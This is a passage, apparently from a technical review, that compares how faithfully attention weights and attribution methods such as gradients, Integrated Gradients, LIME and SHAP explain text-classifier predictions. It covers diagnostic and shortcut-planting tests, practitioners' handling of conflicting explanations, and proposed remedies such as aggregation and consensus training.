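Neely and colleagues recommend diagnostic tests instead of correlations. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) provides a well-known set of such tests. It compared gradient-based methods, LIME, a sampling version of the Shapley value, and occlusion, which replaces one token at a time with zeros. It applied them to a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, using e-SNLI, film reviews and tweet sentiment as tasks. The study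 did not test attention, although researchers often cite it as a better way to judge attention.

Atanasova and colleagues measure five properties:

- Agreement with people is how well the ranking places the words that human annotators highlighted near the top.
- Confidence indication is how accurately a simple regression can predict the model's confidence from the gap between the scores for the predicted label and those for the other labels.
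- Faithfulness is how quickly performance falls as they mask 10%, 20% and finally 100% of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked.
- Rationale consistency compares pairs of models with the same architecture. If two models have similar internal activations for a text, their explanations should be similar too.
- Dataset consistency applies the same idea to pairs of texts and a single model.

The table gives the average over all five properties on e-SNLI, rescaled so that 1 is the best possible value. A gradient contains one number for each dimension of a token's embedding, so Atanasova and colleagues had to combine these numbers into one score per token. They tried both the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares).

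| Method | BERT | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, mean | 0.772 | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.364 | 0.576 | 0.432 |
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.571 | 0.759 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.554 | 0.609 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.479 | 0.460 | 0.606 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.166 |

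Gradient-based methods ranked first or second for every combination of model and task. But the choice of pooling changed the score of input times gradient on BERT from 0.364 to 0.796, a larger difference than between most pairs of methods.

The weaker version is the standard one. Averaging the products of input and gradient over d dimensions gives

(1/d) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = (1/d) ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

which ranks tokens exactly as the usual dot product does. Positive and negative parts can cancel in this sum. A token with the products 3 and −3 gets a mean of 0, below a token with 1 and 1. By the L2 norm, the first token scores 4.2 and the second 1.4. Two studies that both report "input times gradient" can therefore rank the same words in opposite orders. Jain and Wallace used the absolute value of the dot product, which still lets the parts cancel.

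The average over five properties is a poor measure of faithfulness. One of the properties, agreement with people, measures plausibility, and only one directly tests what happens when important words are removed. For BERT on film reviews, random scores averaged 0.517, higher than the sampled Shapley value (0.481) or occlusion (0.323). But Atanasova and colleagues also found that gradient-based methods did best on the faithfulness property alone.

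### Planting the right answer

Removal tests never reveal which words a model really used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got around this by teaching models a rule of their own. They added two artificial tokens, written here as #0 and #1, to a copy of some training texts and set the labels to follow one of three rules:

- With a single token, #0 always means label 0 and #1 always means label 1.
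- With a token in context, #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- With an ordered pair, the text contains both tokens and the label depends on which comes first.

The modified texts made each dataset 20% larger. To check that a model had learned the rule, Bastings and colleagues tested it on new texts in which the rule determined every label. Models trained on the enlarged datasets were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%. The planted tokens must therefore be the most important ones in these texts. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that a method places at the top of its ranking.

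The table gives precision on short film reviews (SST-2), with the three rules in the order above.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28, 0.23, 0.28 | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 1.00, 0.87, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 |
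| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 |

No method performs best on every model and rule. The L2 norm of the gradient is nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically finds only one of the two tokens in the more complex rules. Input times gradient is excellent on the LSTM for the single-token and ordered-pair rules, but poor on BERT. A good result on the simplest rule doesn't reliably predict good results on the others. On the longer IMDB reviews, input times gradient on the LSTM falls from 1.00 for a single token to 0.35 for a token in context.

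Integrated Gradients depends heavily on its baseline. For the ordered pair on BERT, precision is 0.14 with a padding baseline and 0.71 with mask tokens. Neely and colleagues used padding for DistilBERT, so some of the weak agreement they found may come from a baseline that suits such models badly. However, for a single token on SST-2, padding did slightly better than masks.

Bastings and colleagues' protocol would also work for attention, which they did not test. A developer could plant a rule in the training data and check whether attention rollout ranks the rule's tokens first.

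Such a test would still cover only the planted tokens. Nobody knows the correct ranking of the remaining words, and precision ignores it. Because tau depends mostly on those words, two methods with perfect precision can have a tau close to 0. Attribution methods could therefore agree as weakly as they do on DistilBERT and all be reliable for finding simple shortcuts.

Madsen and colleagues object that a model may behave very differently on texts with a shortcut than on ordinary ones. A planted token determines the label, alone or with one other token, whereas many words in an ordinary review may each contribute a little. High precision is a good reason to use a method to find similar shortcuts, but a weak reason to trust how it ranks the words in an ordinary review.

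### Where the tests conflict

In both the retraining and planting tests on film reviews, input times gradient beats the plain gradient for LSTMs but loses to it for BERT-like transformers. In Recursive ROAR on SST, input times gradient scores 28.0 and the plain gradient 7.6 on the LSTM, but 18.6 and 26.1 on RoBERTa. Because the two tests work so differently, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the best method depends on the model.

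The two tests give conflicting results for Integrated Gradients. In Recursive ROAR, it had the highest score on RoBERTa for both film-review datasets, using a baseline of zeros. With the same baseline on BERT, it found 29% to 59% of the planted tokens in film reviews, far fewer than the plain gradient did.

The results for attention conflict just as sharply. Attention does worse than the gradient on comprehensiveness in all seven ERASER datasets, but better in all eight Recursive ROAR datasets, though sometimes by less than the margin of error. The studies differ in their models, tasks and way of removing words, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Retraining may explain the conflict, but so may the BERT layers that come before attention in most of the ERASER models.

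Tests that do not retrain the model often give it unnatural inputs. To avoid this problem, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a specified set of changes to the input, and only if the model has seen such changes in training. By this standard, deleting words from a text is not a valid test for a model trained only on complete texts.

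A test can also resemble one of the methods it evaluates. LIME hides words and records the output, and ERASER tests it by removing words and recording the output. LIME has the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, which may partly reflect this similarity. But such similarity does not guarantee the best score. Gradient-based methods did better than LIME, occlusion and the Shapley value in Atanasova and colleagues' masking test.

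Researchers have therefore begun to test the tests. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines the diagnosticity of a metric F as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Testing a faithfulness metric requires pairs of explanations for which the more faithful one is already known. Random scores provide easy pairs, since almost any serious method should be more faithful than they are. But a metric that correctly ranks random scores lower may still be unreliable for choosing between attention and Integrated Gradients.

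Faithfulness tests can disagree about written explanations as well as attribution scores. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two such tests to explanations that language models wrote in ordinary sentences. On a set of commonsense questions, the tests gave opposite results in 48% of cases, averaged over four models.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that only some of these conflicts are technical. If researchers agree on what should replace a removed word, they can check which software comes closest to that replacement. They cannot choose between sufficiency and comprehensiveness this way, because that choice depends on what the explanation is for.

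### Should attribution methods replace attention?

Bastings and Filippova start with the purpose of an explanation. They argue for attribution methods only when a developer needs a faithful answer about which input words mattered, which they consider the usual user and goal in the debate over attention. They also reject convenience as a reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one extra line of code and one backward pass through the model.

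The argument is convincing about which methods are designed to measure the right thing, but those methods can still measure it inaccurately. Integrated Gradients covers the whole path from input to output, yet attention beat it on six of eight datasets in Recursive ROAR. In the planting test, Integrated Gradients often missed the only words that determined the label. A developer who replaced an attention heat map with Integrated Gradients could end up with a worse explanation.

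Bastings and Filippova anticipate some of this. They don't endorse a particular attribution method, and they acknowledge that some methods are unreliable and that removing parts of an input makes it unnatural. They also accept that attention may be useful for other purposes, such as studying what individual attention heads do or helping people complete a task faster.

Their advice is still reasonable for a developer looking for simple shortcuts in BERT-like models, because the L2 norm of the gradient did so well there. For the LSTM classifiers central to the original debate, the evidence does not support a general preference for attribution methods. The developer would have to test several methods, including attention, on their own model and task.

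### A user study of heat maps

Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether explanations help people understand a model in cases where attention matches feature importance. They showed 180 people the predictions of a network that identifies bird species. One group saw no explanations, and eight other groups each saw a different kind. Participants then judged when the model would be right or wrong.

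The five kinds of explanation that Akula and Zhu call attention-based, all heat maps, did not improve these judgements significantly over no explanation. Two of the other three kinds did. One names concepts that influenced the prediction, such as stripes, and the other shows what change to the picture would have led to a different answer. Participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the other kinds between 6.1 and 7.4.

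The title is misleading, because the five methods produce heat maps of important image regions, not of attention weights. They include LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad, which are attribution methods. Akula and Zhu also relied on earlier studies of image classification instead of measuring whether these maps matched feature importance in their own model.

If the result carries over to text, it counts against heat maps in general, including the ones that Bastings and Filippova prefer to attention. But it may not carry over to the developers they have in mind as users. The participants had no background in computer vision or machine learning, and a developer looking for a shortcut in a model has a much narrower question than whether the model will classify the next bird correctly.

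## How practitioners meet disagreement and what is proposed to reduce it

Developers often compare several explanations of the same prediction. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, a 2022 preprint published in a journal in 2024, 22 of 25 data scientists (88%) said they almost always use more than one method, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into conflicting results. Krishna and colleagues recruited the participants through groups and mailing lists for explainable machine learning at three US companies, so data scientists in general probably compare methods less often.

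### What data scientists count as disagreement

Almost all participants (96%) thought that scores were not comparable across methods. They looked instead at whether two methods chose the same top features, usually the top five to ten, and many also checked the order (72%) and the direction (76%) of those features. One participant described two explanations of a refused loan, one with bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and the other with it counting against. Most (64%) also checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

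Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six metrics. The simplest is feature agreement, the overlap between the top k features of methods A and B:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

The table defines all six metrics and gives the results for LIME and KernelSHAP on an image classifier. The first four rank features by absolute value.

| Metric | What it measures | LIME and KernelSHAP, images |
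|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both methods select | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both select and put in the same position | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both select and give the same sign | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features | 0.90 |
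| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the chosen set that both put in the same order | 0.93 |

Without ties, a pairwise rank agreement of p is the same as a Kendall's tau of 2p − 1.

### Results on text, images and tables

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They did not include attention, so their results show how much these methods disagree with one another but not whether attention disagrees with them more.

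The text experiment used an ordinary LSTM trained to sort AG News texts into four topics, with k set to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

The paper treats a rank agreement below 0.1 as disagreement about more than 90% of the top features, which is too strong. If two methods select the same 11 words in the same order, except that one moves the first word to the end, every word has a different position. Rank agreement is then 0, although feature agreement is 1 and tau over the 11 words is 0.64. Feature agreement better measures whether two heat maps highlight the same words. For the gradient and input times gradient, it was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for two unrelated rankings of a text this long.

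On images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and agreed closely. The gradient-based methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on the size of the features, which fits the finding that methods agree better on phrases than on single words. But the two groups of image results differed in method as well as feature size. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed strongly on criminal-justice data, where both scored the same seven features, so feature size cannot be the whole explanation.

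### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared explanations of a neural network trained on those criminal-justice data. The network predicts whether COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations. For each pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues chose the defendant for whom the two explanations correlated best, according to an appendix. Even so, participants answered 68% of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

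When participants saw a conflict involving KernelSHAP, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. For input times gradient, the figure was 7.0%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%).

None of these reasons shows which explanation is faithful to this particular network. One participant noticed that input times gradient gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and suspected that the data was biased. Someone who relied on intuition and rejected that explanation because it looked wrong might miss the bias that an audit is supposed to find.

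The paper's best-known figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements, is based on only the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their daily work. Seven of them had personal rules, such as using a favourite algorithm or a well-documented package, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

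One proposal is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained small neural networks to classify accurately and to have similar gradient and Integrated Gradients scores. In effect, training minimises

(1 − λ) · classification loss − λ · [μ · Spearman + (1 − μ) · Pearson]

where the two correlations compare the methods' scores, λ sets how much agreement matters and μ balances ranks against raw scores. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second λ, which would reward disagreement and is presumably a slip.)

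On housing data, with λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%, or from a tau of about 0.12 to 0.58. Accuracy fell as agreement rose, by less than two percentage points in an example on electricity data, but the networks remained more accurate than linear models.

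To check that the explanations were still informative, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that could not help with the task. For ordinary networks trained on bank-marketing data, SmoothGrad ranked at least one random feature in its top five in 43.1% of cases. With the new training, this fell below 1%. This rules out the possibility that the methods agree only because their scores have become meaningless. But it is weak evidence that the explanations are more faithful, because the ordinary networks may have accidentally learned to react to some random features. If so, SmoothGrad was right to highlight them, and the training improved the network rather than the explanation.

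The training also made the networks closer to linear, which can make attribution methods agree. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made them more linear too but hardly increased agreement, so linearity alone does not explain the gain.

Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus does not make a model inherently more interpretable. Like the conicity and tying penalties for text classifiers, their method produces a different model and does not help explain an existing one. A developer who has trained a model so that two attribution methods agree can also no longer treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

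### Combining explanations

Another approach leaves the model alone and averages the scores of several methods. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose a weight for each method, with all weights positive or zero and summing to 1, so that the combination does as well as possible on a chosen measure of quality. One such measure is infidelity, which compares the scores with the effects of removing features:

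infidelity = average of (total score of the removed features − actual fall in the output)²

The review with "superb", "brilliant" and "funny" shows how combining can help. Each of the two praise words has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5. Suppose the test removes "superb", "brilliant" or both, equally often:

| Removed | Actual fall | Leave-one-out predicts | Shapley value predicts | Equal average predicts |
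|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| brilliant | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Infidelity** | | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.125 |

The average of the two methods has lower infidelity than either method alone. Decker and colleagues prove that a combination's infidelity equals the weighted average of the methods' infidelities minus a measure of how far their predictions differ. Here the result is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. Disagreement therefore helps lower infidelity, because opposite errors partly cancel. The best mixture gives the Shapley value two thirds of the weight and has an infidelity of 0.111.

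This improves one kind of faithfulness as well as agreement. But the best mixture gives each praise word 0.33 and "funny" 0.4, so "funny" ranks first even though the praise words together contribute 1 of the 1.4 points. A praise word's mixed score is also hard to explain to a reader, because it is neither the effect of deleting the word nor the word's average effect over all orders. The best weights also depend on which removals the test includes.

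The choice of quality measure matters just as much. Decker and colleagues can also choose the weights for robustness, so that the scores change little when someone adds slight noise to the input. On the image network VGG16, the average change was 0.52 to 0.99 for seven individual methods, 0.60 for their plain average and 0.42 for the combination weighted for robustness. The most robust single method was guided backpropagation, a modified gradient. Sarpong and Commey's survey lists it among the methods that fail a basic check, because its heat maps stay largely the same after researchers randomise the network's weights. A combination can therefore become more stable by relying on a method that reveals little about the model.

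Optimising infidelity avoids that mistake but still relies on a single test of faithfulness. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared such tests on tabular data and found that they also disagree with one another.

A simpler ensemble in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages the feature rankings from DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. It penalises features to which the methods assign different signs, treating this disagreement as a symptom of instability. The penalty is reasonable if the disagreement comes from noise, but signs can also differ because words interact. In "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", for example, the word "but" lowered the score by itself and raised it in context. The penalty could then push an important word down the ranking.

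### Finding regions where methods agree

Herbinger and colleagues try to remove a cause of the disagreement instead of averaging the conflicting explanations. Their method, GRANITE, uses a decision tree to divide the possible inputs into regions, choosing the splits that bring two explanations closest together. It then recalculates the explanations within each region, using only inputs from that region for comparison.

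Suppose a model's output contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ is equally often 1 and −1. The pure effect of x₁, which averages over x₂, is 0, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. If GRANITE splits the inputs by the value of x₂, both effects are 3x₁ where x₂ is 1 and −3x₁ where x₂ is −1.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. Splitting by working day separated two patterns in the effect of the hour, with rush-hour peaks on working days and an afternoon peak on other days. After three levels of splits, which allow at most eight regions, 2% to 16% of the original disagreement remained, depending on the model and the pair of explanations.

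The scores in each region can be faithful answers to a narrower question, such as how the hour matters compared with other hours on working days, but they are not more accurate answers to the original question. GRANITE also needs many regions when effects change gradually, and it was tested only on tabular data.

Texts could be split into regions by whether they contain a particular word. In the three-word example, adding "superb" never changes the score of a review that contains "brilliant", so all methods would give "superb" 0 in that region. "Brilliant" would also get 0, because every review in the region contains it. The methods would agree, but the heat map wouldn't show that the two words contribute together. A reader would have to learn that from the region's description. Real texts have thousands of possible words to split on, so there could quickly be too many regions to be useful.

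### Checking the settings first

Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol that changes neither the model nor the scores. Before reporting that two methods disagree, a researcher should:

1. Check that both explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or word fragments.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of a missing feature.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with more samples or steps.
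4. Report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

The third step can reveal errors, and correcting them brings the scores closer to the method's definition. Krishna and colleagues had already taken similar precautions. On the COMPAS data, they computed exact Shapley values from all 128 subsets of the seven features, and for the other sampling methods they increased the number of samples until the scores settled. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found there.

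Sarpong and Commey also provide a ten-item reporting checklist, which includes the baseline, random seeds and whether the scores are signed or absolute. Such a checklist would have made it much easier to find out why two studies of BiLSTMs reported such different levels of agreement between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

The protocol's second step is less helpful to someone who has to act on an explanation. If leave-one-out and the Shapley value differ because they define importance differently, this would not be a real disagreement under the protocol. But the developer still has to choose which one to show, and the choice depends on what the reader wants to know.

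Comparisons between attention weights and gradient scores fail the first step, because only the gradient scores are specific to a particular label. By this standard, the weak correlations reported in 2019 do not establish a real disagreement. But the same mismatch is a reason not to present attention weights as the explanation of a particular label. Sarpong and Commey themselves consider attention a partial attribution at best, because it does not show why the attended tokens matter for the prediction.

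### When models disagree instead of methods

Conflicting explanations can also come from different models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used SHAP throughout to compare four tree-based models with logistic regression on 24 datasets. Average accuracies were between 79% and 83%. The comparison included only cases for which all five models predicted the same label.

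In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models differed on at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they had none in common. The first figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because it includes pairs that shared two of their top three features. By a stricter measure, 35.4% of the comparisons had a Spearman correlation below 0.5. Tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another and 0.42 with logistic regression.

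Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model causes the gap, relying most on a controlled experiment with identical training data. Two copies of XGBoost, a tree-based model, trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. This control is weaker than it looks because XGBoost does not sample its training data at random by default, so a new seed probably produced the same model. Neural networks do vary between training runs, and 34.4% of the comparisons between them had a correlation below 0.5. This figure is more relevant to language models, although the study used tabular data.

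Two models can have conflicting explanations that are both perfectly faithful, which is a different problem from two methods giving different answers to the same question about one model. For some COMPAS defendants whom both XGBoost and logistic regression rate as high-risk, the main factor is prior convictions in XGBoost and age in logistic regression. Using the same baseline for both explanations would not remove this conflict, and averaging them would not accurately describe either model.

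Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the correlations between the explanations from all pairs of models for each case. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a pattern would hold for a different model. It does not measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model it describes. A defendant who asks why a particular model rated them as high-risk needs an explanation of that model, even if another model would have reached the same rating for other reasons.

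### Choosing whether to show an attention heat map

There are no results for any of these remedies on attention in a language model, so a developer cannot assume that any of them would make an attention heat map trustworthy. If readers will use the heat map to judge whether the label depends on a particular word, the developer can remove that word and show how the output changes. If the heat map is meant to show where the model gathers information, attention may be suitable, but the caption should name the layers and heads and explain that the colours do not show support for the label.

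A heat map from a second method helps only if the developer has decided beforehand what to do when the two maps conflict. Otherwise the developer may choose between them by intuition or a general preference for one method, as participants in the online study often did. One option is to test both rankings by removing each one's top words from a sample of the developer's own texts.

As another check, a developer could use the method of Decker and colleagues, including attention among the candidate explanations and choosing the weights that minimise infidelity. If attention usually gets a weight near 0, it adds little to the other methods in predicting the effects of removing words. A large weight would be a reason to keep it, at least for that model and kind of text.
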